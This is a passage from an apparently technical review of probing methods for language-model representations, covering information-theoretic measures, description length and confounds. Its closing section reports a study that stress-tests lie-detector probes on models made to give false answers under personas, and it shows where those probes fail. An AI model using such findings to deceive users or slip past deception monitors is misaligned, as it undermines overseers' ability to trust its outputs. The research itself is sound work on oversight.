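BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits before seeing any vector, so BERT's gain of 0.16 bits over fastText is 4.4% of that. Pimentel and colleagues infer that a word's part of speech is rarely ambiguous and that tagging is an uninformative task for probes. But the percentage understates BERT's contribution, because fastText left 0.39 bits unexplained and BERT removed about 40% of that.

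BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages when the probe had to name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. The gain was largest in English, where the remaining uncertainty was 0.45 bits with BERT and 1.00 with fastText, a difference of 12.2% of the total uncertainty.

The negative gains look impossible, because a BERT vector determines its word and therefore also that word's fastText vector. They arise because each cross-entropy includes the probe's own error:

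estimated gain = true gain + KL(fastText probe) − KL(BERT probe).

In Turkish, the BERT probe must have fallen short of the ideal by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such errors to how hard it is to learn the necessary functions from limited data. The amount of data is not the whole explanation, since the BERT probe did better than the fastText probe in Marathi, with about 3,000 training words, and worse in Finnish, with more than 160,000. The quality of the fastText vectors and of BERT's training in each language probably matters too.

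These results weaken the case for treating probing as an estimate of mutual information. Even the best of 50 powerful probes fell so far short of ideal that it gave gains with the wrong sign. The experiment measured how well these probes could use each kind of vector with the data available. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

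### What a low cross-entropy can come from

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same algebra to defend the question that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. Replacing H(Z|h) with H(Z) − I(Z;h) gives

cross-entropy = H(Z) − I(Z;h) + KL(p‖q).

H(Z) depends only on the labels, so a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence. Zhu and Rudzicz take high mutual information to mean that the representation is rich in knowledge, and low KL divergence to mean that the probe has learned the task. They conclude that the dichotomy between these two explanations is valid.

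The theorem about lossless representations, however, implies that if every layer is lossless, I(Z;h) is the same for all of them and for an untrained network. Any difference in cross-entropy between them must then come from the KL term in the formula. That term depends on the vectors as well as on what the probe learned. It is small when the vectors are arranged so that a probe of the chosen kind can come close to the true probabilities. The effect of training on a lossless representation therefore appears in the term that Zhu and Rudzicz assign to the probe.

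They also compared control functions, which randomise the vectors, with control tasks, which randomise the labels. Selectivity normally uses accuracy, so they used cross-entropy instead to put both methods in the same units. The error of each method is then a difference between two KL divergences, one for the real probe and one for the control probe. With perfect randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe, so in theory the two methods are nearly equivalent.

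Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment gives this conclusion little support. They trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They describe this as high agreement because the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same method were no better, at 0.06 to 0.18, but all these values are close to zero. A probe that ranked high on one measure could rank almost anywhere on the other, so the choice of control can change which probe a researcher selects.

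### Usable information

The most direct reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed an alternative that takes into account what the observer is able to compute. Let V be a probe family, such as all linear classifiers. Then

H_V(Z|h) = the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can achieve when it receives h,

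H_V(Z) = the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can achieve without h,

I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h).

The last quantity is the usable information. It is never negative, because the family must allow a probe to ignore its input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. The measure that Pimentel and colleagues chose is therefore the special case in which the observer has unlimited computing power.

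Hewitt and colleagues explain the difference between mutual information and usable information with an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, since an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt the document. A classifier that counts words would learn the topic easily from the readable version and almost nothing from the encrypted one. Decrypting the document therefore creates usable information for this classifier without changing the mutual information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. By the same reasoning, an encoding that gave every sentence its own whole number would have as much mutual information with grammar as BERT's vectors do, but nobody would find it as useful.

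The earlier example of a vector with two yes-or-no features shows the same effect in numbers. The property is whether the features agree, and all four combinations are equally common. The vector determines the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer computes whether the features agree and stores the result as a third number, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The layer has added no new information about the property, but it has done a computation that a linear probe could not do.

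Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, so choosing it is part of stating the research question. For example, Hewitt and Manning proposed that a linear transformation of a model's vectors makes the squared distances between words match their distances in the grammatical tree. Later researchers tested other geometries and found some that may fit better. A powerful multilayer probe would have succeeded under any of these hypotheses, so its success could not have shown which one fits best.

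Usable information also explains the negative gains, because fastText vectors can have more usable information than BERT's for a particular family of probes, even though the BERT vector determines the word. But H_V is defined by the best probe in the family, which training on a few thousand words may not find. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and faster for less complex families, so a restricted family also has a statistical advantage. Unlike description length, usable information does not account for how many examples a probe needs to learn.

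The definition of usable information also doesn't remove the need for controls. Linear probes learned many of the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task, so ELMo's vectors contain plenty of usable information about labels that ELMo never saw. A positive value for usable information shows only that some probe in the family can predict the property, not that the model learned it.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

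Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave open which family is correct. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the paper on mutual information, argue that researchers should not settle on a single level of complexity, because the simplest and the most complex probes both give useless results.

If only simplicity matters, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging is often a one-hot code, which identifies the word and contains nothing else. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, and a very simple probe can hardly use any other information. In an English treebank, looking up each word's label was right 86% of the time. If only accuracy matters, the researcher ends up building the best possible tagger, which is ordinary language technology work. The tagger's accuracy depends mainly on how much information the sentence contains about the labels.

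Their solution borrows Pareto optimality from economics. A probe is Pareto optimal if no competing probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and accuracies of 90%, 94% and 92%. The probe with a complexity of 0.7 is not Pareto optimal, because the one at 0.5 is simpler and more accurate. The other two form the frontier, which shows the highest accuracy at each level of complexity. Researchers can compare whole frontiers, or the area under each one (its hypervolume) over a fixed range of complexity.

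Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank and the nuclear norm of the weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions that the probe reads from the vector, and the nuclear norm measures the overall size of the weights. For multilayer probes, they shuffled the labels of individual words and measured accuracy on the training data. This accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise, which the shuffled test scores in many recent papers do not.

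When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot codes did better than BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The nuclear norm may explain part of this result. If every number in a vector doubles, a probe needs weights only half as large to make the same predictions, so representations with larger numbers seem to need simpler probes. But rank, which doesn't have this problem, gave similar results.

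Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that tagging is too easy and recommend dependency parsing, in which the probe must recover the whole tree by finding the word that each word depends on. They used a standard parser but removed the part that processes context, so any information about context had to come from the vectors. The table gives hypervolumes for the shuffled-label measure, where higher values are better.

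| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

BERT did better than fastText in four of the five languages, by as much as 0.17 in English. The exception is Marathi, whose treebank has only about 3,000 training words. Two later variants of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, scored 0.57 and 0.54 in English. BERT's advantage over fastText supports the claim that contextual vectors make more syntax available, and suggests that the poor results on tagging were largely due to the task.

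A frontier still depends on how the researcher defines complexity, which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues regard as an open problem. They also advise against reporting the hypervolume (the area under the curve) without the curve itself. Two representations can have the same area even though one is better for simple probes and the other for complex ones, a difference the method is meant to reveal.

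### Do linear probes deserve a special place?

Linear probes are a precisely defined class, and they are quick to train and easy to compare across studies. These advantages do not depend on how language models work. The stronger justification for using them is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions in activation space.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without such a restriction in a method that tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher learns a reversible map that rearranges a layer's activations, replaces the part supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables with the same part from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for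 any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map will match the two.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on language models that had to work out who receives an object in a short story about two people. With powerful non-linear maps, even models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Linear maps therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, while the powerful maps did not. But linear maps may miss information that the trained model encodes in another form. Sutter and colleagues remark that the debate over probes never resolved this trade-off.

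In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt argued against building intuitions on linearity. The note is about steering, where a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. If directions correspond to concepts, a longer vector should produce more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should combine their concepts. Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors that violate both expectations. One vector steered a model towards a different task at each of four lengths. In another experiment, two vectors steered towards different tasks, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

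Critics could object that an optimiser can find strange vectors that never occur when the model processes text. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives, such as the difference between two average activations, are not clearly more natural, and invites critics to define "natural" precisely. The reply is fair for steering methods, but the experiments prove only that such vectors exist. They do not show how often the model's own activations behave this way, and Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear.

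Steering is also an unreliable guide to what a model represents. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors for 950 concepts on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many learned features, recovered the matching feature among its top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. This low rate may be partly due to the autoencoder. But if a vector can change behaviour without matching the concept, odd effects of steering are also weak evidence about how the model normally encodes concepts.

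Hewitt says linear probes work well, and Hewitt's results are consistent with this. A probe only has to separate the activations that occur when the model processes real examples. It can do so accurately even if later layers respond in a complicated way when someone adds a multiple of the probe's direction to them.

However, the results count against treating a probe's score as the strength of a concept. A linear probe aligned with Hewitt's first vector would give the four steered states increasing scores, as if they contained more and more of one thing, while the model was performing four different tasks. No single cut-off on that score would pick out the second task, because any cut-off that included it would also include either the first or the last two. A deception probe may separate honest from deceptive examples very well at the scores found in its test data, but interpreting much higher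 scores, or scores after someone has steered the model, requires a separate test.

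## How can ease of extraction be measured?

Restricting a probe measures ease of extraction only indirectly, because the result depends on how tightly the researcher restricts it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort directly, using description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

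### A sender, a receiver and a probe

Suppose Alice has a model's vectors for a set of words and the words' labels. Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending a label with K possible values takes log2 K bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, she can send that label in −log2 p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits for 0.9. The total is the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by the number of labels.

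However, Bob does not start with the probe, because training one takes labels. If the bits that convey the probe didn't count, Alice would do best with a huge probe that had memorised every label, since she would then need no extra bits to send the labels. Description length therefore includes these bits. Voita and Titov use two different codes to do this.

### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure, and they divide the data into S blocks. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They train a new probe on both blocks, use it for the third, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The length of the code is

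L = t1·log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(labels of block i+1 | their vectors), summed over i = 1, …, S−1,

where t1 is the number of labels in the first block and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

In an invented example, Alice sends 1,000 yes-or-no labels in four blocks, using either representation A or representation B.

| Block size | Labels the probe has trained on | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
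|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| 1,000 | | | 330 | | 450 |

The last probes for A and B are equally good, so comparing only those would show no difference. A's code is 120 bits shorter because a probe needs fewer examples to learn the property from A. Researchers often also report compression, which is the code length without a probe divided by the code length with one. Compression is 1,000/330, or 3.0, for A and 2.2 for B.

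Voita and Titov made each training set about twice as large as the one before, from 0.1% of the data to 50%, so they had to train ten probes to compute each code length. They also estimated how much of the code length is due to the probe by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels with a probe trained on all of them. If that probe needs 0.2 bits per label, the labels take up 200 bits, which leaves 130 bits for A's probe and 250 for B's.

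Treating this remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the probe is an interpretation, since Alice uses every bit to send labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justified this interpretation in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They proved that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The remainder may therefore overstate that length, and the proof doesn't cover probes that get many of their training labels wrong.

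### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice does send the weights. Sending them at full precision would be hopeless. Voita and Titov's default probe for ELMo has about two million weights, which at 32 bits each would cost 66 million bits, about 13 times as much as sending all the labels without a probe. But most weights don't need that precision. The variational code therefore replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and a weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions costs little to send. Its length is

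L = KL(β‖α) + the expected cost of the labels for weights drawn from β,

where α is a prior distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term is the cost of the probe. Training minimises the sum, so a weight moves away from the prior only if this saves more bits on the labels than it costs. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours zero, which removes unnecessary units from the probe during training.

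The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and its usual training procedure. Whitney, Song and colleagues warn in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) that its length can vary a lot with the order of the examples when the dataset is small, so it is best to average over several orders. The variational code requires a different kind of probe and longer training, but it shows how large a probe the task needs. Its lengths may also be much too long, as Blier and Ollivier found for image classifiers in 2018. Voita and Titov found no such problem with ELMo, and suspect that the earlier result came from the particular variational method.

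### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, including its control task, with a probe that had two intermediate layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which has no information about context. Code lengths are in kilobits and cover about 950,000 labels.

| Layer | Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
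| 0 | Part of speech | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Part of speech | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Part of speech | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task, but the code for the control task is over 60% longer. Accuracy and description length measure different things, although Voita and Titov conclude that description length is right here and accuracy is wrong. With enough examples, a probe can memorise nearly all the control labels, while the real tags of ambiguous words remain uncertain without context. The real tags still take less effort to learn, because they follow a pattern that a probe can learn from a few words and apply to others.

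At layer 1, the variational probe for part of speech was also smaller than the one for the control task. Training left 55 and 35 units in its two intermediate layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task.

Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2 for part of speech, while selectivity ranks them in the opposite order. As with accuracy, part of layer 1's lead may come from encoding word identity more clearly, since the codes for the control task are longer at layer 2.

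### Trained and untrained networks

Voita and Titov next compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained embedding layer but had random matrices above it. They used seven tasks: tagging; labeling phrases, grammatical relations, names, semantic roles (such as who performs an action) and relations between two nouns; and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The table gives accuracies for layer 1 and online code lengths in kilobits.

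| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, embeddings | Code, trained | Code, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase type | 86.4% | 77.6% | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0% | 90.3% | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Type of name | 95.0% | 93.5% | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic role | 91.9% | 84.4% | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Same referent | 92.9% | 90.7% | 60 | 51 | 65 |
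| Relation between nouns | 75.2% | 69.1% | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

For part of speech, the untrained network is only 2.1 points less accurate, but its code is 53% longer. The code lengths also show that training contributes much more to some tasks than to others. Compared with the embeddings, the trained layer saves 270 kilobits on part of speech, and the untrained layer saves 168, or 62% as much. The untrained layer saves only 12% as much as the trained one for phrase types and 9% as much for semantic roles. For shared reference, it does worse than the embeddings alone.

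Voita and Titov report that the untrained network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. At layer 1, this is true when the gain is measured by the online code's compression ratio. When it is measured in bits saved, the untrained network gains more than half as much as the trained one on three of the seven tasks. The untrained layer also compresses the part-of-speech labels by a factor of 38.5, so a short code is not evidence that the model learned the property. Description length therefore needs an untrained-model baseline, just as accuracy does.

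The two codes mostly agree, but not always. For shared reference at layer 2, the variational code is slightly longer for the trained network than for the untrained one (56.8 against 54.3), while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

### How stable are the results?

Voita and Titov also varied the probe in the part-of-speech experiment, using one or two intermediate layers with 50 to 1,000 units each. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task in eight of the ten settings and lower in the other two. The code for the real task was shorter in all ten. With the online code, its length varied little, from 163 to 173 kilobits, while the length for the control task ranged from 275 to 438. The ranking of ELMo's layers by description length was the same in every setting and for all five random seeds they tried.

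These experiments show that the measure is stable when the size of a multilayer probe changes, but none of the ten settings was a linear probe. Description length depends on the probe family, just as usable information does. For example, a multilayer probe could learn the rule for whether two yes-or-no features agree, but a linear probe could never shorten the code for it. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own measures and suggest combining several kinds of probe, for example by letting the code switch between them.

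The choice of prior raises a similar problem. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that a researcher can always "hack" the prior so that a favoured probe counts as simple. The online code has no explicit prior over the weights, so the objection, as stated, does not apply to it. However, the starting weights, learning rate and optimiser have a similar effect, because they determine which rules a probe learns quickly. It is therefore reasonable to compare code lengths when the training procedure is the same, but not across papers that used different procedures.

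### Does the amount of data decide the winner?

A more serious objection, from Whitney and colleagues, is that the ranking of two representations can depend on the size of the dataset. For example, one representation might be a copy of the label with 10% of the copies wrong, while another contains the raw data, from which a probe can work out every label once it has enough examples. The noisy copy has the shorter code when the dataset is small, but the raw data does when it is large.

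The same thing happened with ELMo. With 461 part-of-speech labels, the online code for the embedding layer was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1, but with 474,838 labels it was 76% longer.

Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's loss (its cross-entropy on new examples) against the number of examples it was trained on. An ordinary probing score is one point on this curve, mutual information depends on the loss the curve approaches with unlimited data, and the length of the online code is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two representations cross, these measures can rank the representations differently.

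They propose that the researcher first choose a loss ε that counts as solving the task. Surplus description length then adds up only the loss above ε:

SDL = Σ max(0, loss after i examples − ε).

In the invented example, with ε = 0.2 bits, the surplus is 80 + 30 + 20 = 130 bits for A and 80 + 70 + 100 = 250 bits for B. More data would not change these numbers as long as the loss stayed at or below 0.2. A simpler alternative is ε sample complexity, the number of examples a probe needs to reach a loss of ε. For ε = 0.3, it is 200 for A and 400 for B.

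On ELMo, with ε = 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 labels to reach the target and layer 2 needed all 474,838, while the embedding layer never reached it. With only 461 labels, no layer reached the target, so the method gave lower bounds and no ranking. Withholding a ranking when there are too few labels is an advantage over description length, which always produces one. But the researcher has to choose ε, and a different choice can reverse the ranking if the learning curves cross. Publishing the whole curves avoids that choice and requires training no more probes than the online code does.

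### Probing as a measure of inductive bias

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that researchers should not use the same probe for every representation. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules to others before it has seen any data. Immer and colleagues treat a representation R and a probe specification P (an architecture with a prior over its weights θ) as a single model, and score it by its Bayesian evidence:

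evidence(R, P) = ∫ p(labels | vectors from R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

The evidence is the average probability that probes drawn from the prior give to the actual labels. It is low if the probes are too simple to fit the labels or so flexible that they could fit almost any labels equally well. The inductive bias of R is the highest log evidence that any P in a chosen set achieves.

The evidence is closely related to description length. It is the probability of all the labels, which is the product of each label's probability given the earlier ones. Its negative base-2 logarithm is therefore the length in bits of an online code that sends one label at a time, so a code of 330 bits corresponds to an evidence of 2^−330. This approach adds a search for the best probe for each representation. The search partly answers the objection about priors because it uses the data to select the prior, although the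 researcher still chooses the candidates.

Immer and colleagues tested 28 tasks with linear probes and probes with one or two intermediate layers. Multilingual BERT beat fastText at labelling grammatical relations in all six languages. FastText did better for tense, and for every word-level task in Turkish, perhaps because it builds its vectors from pieces of words and Turkish words consist of many pieces. The best probe for word-level tasks was usually non-linear. Even linear probes could overfit, and for German parts of speech they needed a substantial penalty on large weights to avoid it.

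They also report that random representations never beat trained ones, and present this as solving a known problem with accuracy as a measure. But their random baselines were easy to beat. One gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which contains no information, and the other gave each word a fixed random vector. Neither preserves context as an untrained network does, and untrained networks were the ones that scored surprisingly well in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

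### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the earlier argument, of which both were authors, that probing should estimate mutual information. Mutual information assumes an observer who knows the true probabilities. They replaced this observer with an agent who starts with a prior and learns from a dataset d_N of N examples. For a property Z and a vector h,

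I(h→Z | d_N) = H(Z | d_N) − H(Z | h, d_N).

Each H is the cross-entropy of the agent's predictions on new examples. The agent predicts without the vector in the first term and with it in the second. In the invented example, if "yes" and "no" are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. Bayesian mutual information then grows as follows.

| Labels seen | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
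| 200 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With unlimited data, and under certain technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the agent's probe family contains the true distribution, and to usable information otherwise. With limited data, processing the text can increase Bayesian mutual information, as it can usable information. For example, an agent who has seen only 1,000 examples may learn far more about parts of speech from BERT's vectors than from the raw text. Bayesian mutual information can also be negative, when a vector worsens the predictions of an agent who has seen too little data.

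Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 different amounts of data, from one example to the whole treebank, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. For parts of speech, a fixed random vector for each word eventually gave nearly as much information as fastText but needed far more examples, most clearly in English. This fits the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word. Pimentel and Cotterell conclude that part-of-speech tagging is a useful task for probes after all, if researchers look at small amounts of data. For grammatical relations in English, BERT and its variants gave negative information values when there was little data, while fastText gave positive ones.

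The negative values may be due as much to the probes as to the vectors. The definition requires an agent that averages over all weights that are plausible given the data. This average is too hard to compute for a neural network, so Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable set of weights, which makes overfitting more likely.

### What recent studies use

Studies of large language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly report accuracy or AUROC, sometimes with a control, as Abdelwahab and colleagues and Mehrafarin and Konstas did. Wang and colleagues defined decodability as selectivity, but their control scores hardly changed as the language model trained, so selectivity followed almost the same trend as the raw score for many properties. Learning curves could have shown whether probes needed fewer examples later in the language model's training.

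Description length is still used, but mainly outside work on the largest models. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to features of speech sounds, and uses compression to compare languages whose datasets differ in size. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies description length to gender, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to a time-series model. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) applies usable information to larger models, measuring it layer by layer in Llama models. None of these studies uses the inductive-bias measure or Bayesian mutual information.

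*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) makes an argument similar to description length without computing a code. N random yes-or-no labels contain N bits, so a probe whose weights can store far fewer bits cannot have memorised them, and high accuracy on the training data must come from the language model. A linear probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each could store 65,536 bits, so the argument needs far more labels than that, or evidence that the weights store much less. It also rules out only memorisation, so the labels may still be easy to predict from the input.

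Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure ease by training the language model itself. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, they ask whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. They compute the length of the online code for the training labels as the whole model learns, then subtract the number of labels times the final model's loss on new examples. For representation A in the invented example, this would be 330 − 1,000 × 0.2 = 130 bits. Random labels give a value near zero, because learning them does not help with new examples.

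Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that probes for the abilities of large models are still mostly trained on correct labels and so may learn the task from them. The researchers instead train the language model with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct, and measure how much it improves. In one experiment, they trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint this way on stored answers to arithmetic problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but by only 4.5 percentage points on average. Identifying the best run requires the correct answers, so the average is the fairer measure of what the model can reach without them.

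## Has the probe found the property or something that goes with it?

Selectivity, usable information and description length all take the dataset's labels as given. None of them can distinguish a property from a confound, which is a feature that correlates with the property in the dataset and lets a probe predict the labels without detecting the property. Suppose a language model assigns higher probability to the true statements in a dataset than to the false ones. A probe that detects this probability will then score as well as one that detects truth.

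A control task does not show whether the probe reads truth or likelihood, because its random labels are unrelated to both, and a probe can read likelihood without memorising anything. Comparison with an untrained network does not show this either. The untrained network has not learned which statements are likely, so the probe will be much more accurate on the trained model whichever feature it reads.

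Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a confound even when the property alone is enough to get every label right. Suppose each vector has two numbers, p for the property and c for the confound. The positive examples are (p = 1, c = 1) and (p = 3, c = −1), and the negative ones are the same with all signs reversed. The sign of p alone classifies all four correctly. But a support vector machine chooses the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary if training runs long enough. Using p alone gives a margin of 1, while using p + c gives 1.41. The probe therefore weights both numbers equally, and it misclassifies a new positive example with p = 1 and c = −2. This can happen even if the confound goes with the label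 only among the examples nearest the boundary based on p alone.

### Repeated words in edge-probing test sets

In edge probing, a probe labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them, from their vectors alone. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, searched 17 such datasets for annotation artefacts, which are cues that arise from how people built the dataset. The main artefact was repetition. Some test items also occur in the training data, where they have only one label, so a probe could answer from memory. Such items made up 97% of the test items for part of speech in the Penn Treebank, but only 3% for relations between nouns.

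They trained probes as usual on vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and untrained versions of both, then removed the repeated items from the test sets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a multilayer probe on BERT vectors. The scores on the full test sets were calculated from the percentage drops in the paper.

| Task | Share removed | Trained, full set | Trained, filtered | Untrained, full set | Untrained, filtered |
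|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97 | 97.1 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 48.8 |
| Type of name | 87 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 57.3 |
| Type of grammatical relation | 62 | 93.1 | 86.9 | 65.2 | 44.1 |
| Whether two words are related | 68 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

For part of speech, filtering widened the gap between the trained and untrained networks from 14 points to 35. The untrained network lost more accuracy than the trained one in 11 of the 17 datasets. But the gap hardly changed for predicting whether two words are related, and with a linear probe it was only about one point after filtering.

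Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that untrained networks had looked so good largely because of the datasets. The results for tagging and names support this well. They also suggest that measuring description length may be unnecessary for large datasets, because the length of a linear probe's description depends only on the number of weights and examples. But they leave out the length of the labels' description given the probe, which can differ greatly between two representations.

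The filter removed 97% of the Penn Treebank's test words. These can hardly all have had a single, correct label in training, because giving each word its most frequent tag is right for only about 90% of the treebank. The 97% figure is closer to the share of test words that occur in the training data at all, so the filtered test probably covered only new words, about 1,600 of the 56,684 items. Even for new words, a probe could guess the tag from the word's ending or capital letter.

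### Truth probes and false personas

Repetition is easy to count, but the confounds in probes for truth may be things the model itself computes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, from September 2026, tested for several of these. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B yes-or-no questions under 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the persona, for 8,916 answers in total. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, even if it agreed with the persona, because a falsehood can harm a user whether or not the model is playing a role.

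In this form, the prompt gives the label away, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt. They also built three tests that each reverse one suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier in the conversation, the model earned points for wrong answers, so it now expects to give another one. In every pair, the false answer is the likelier.
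- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves open what she will say. The false answer agrees with her belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in one kind of bracket. The false answer uses the right brackets and the true answer the wrong ones.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama for eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and for a new probe. The first column describes what each was trained on.

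| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
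| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
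| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

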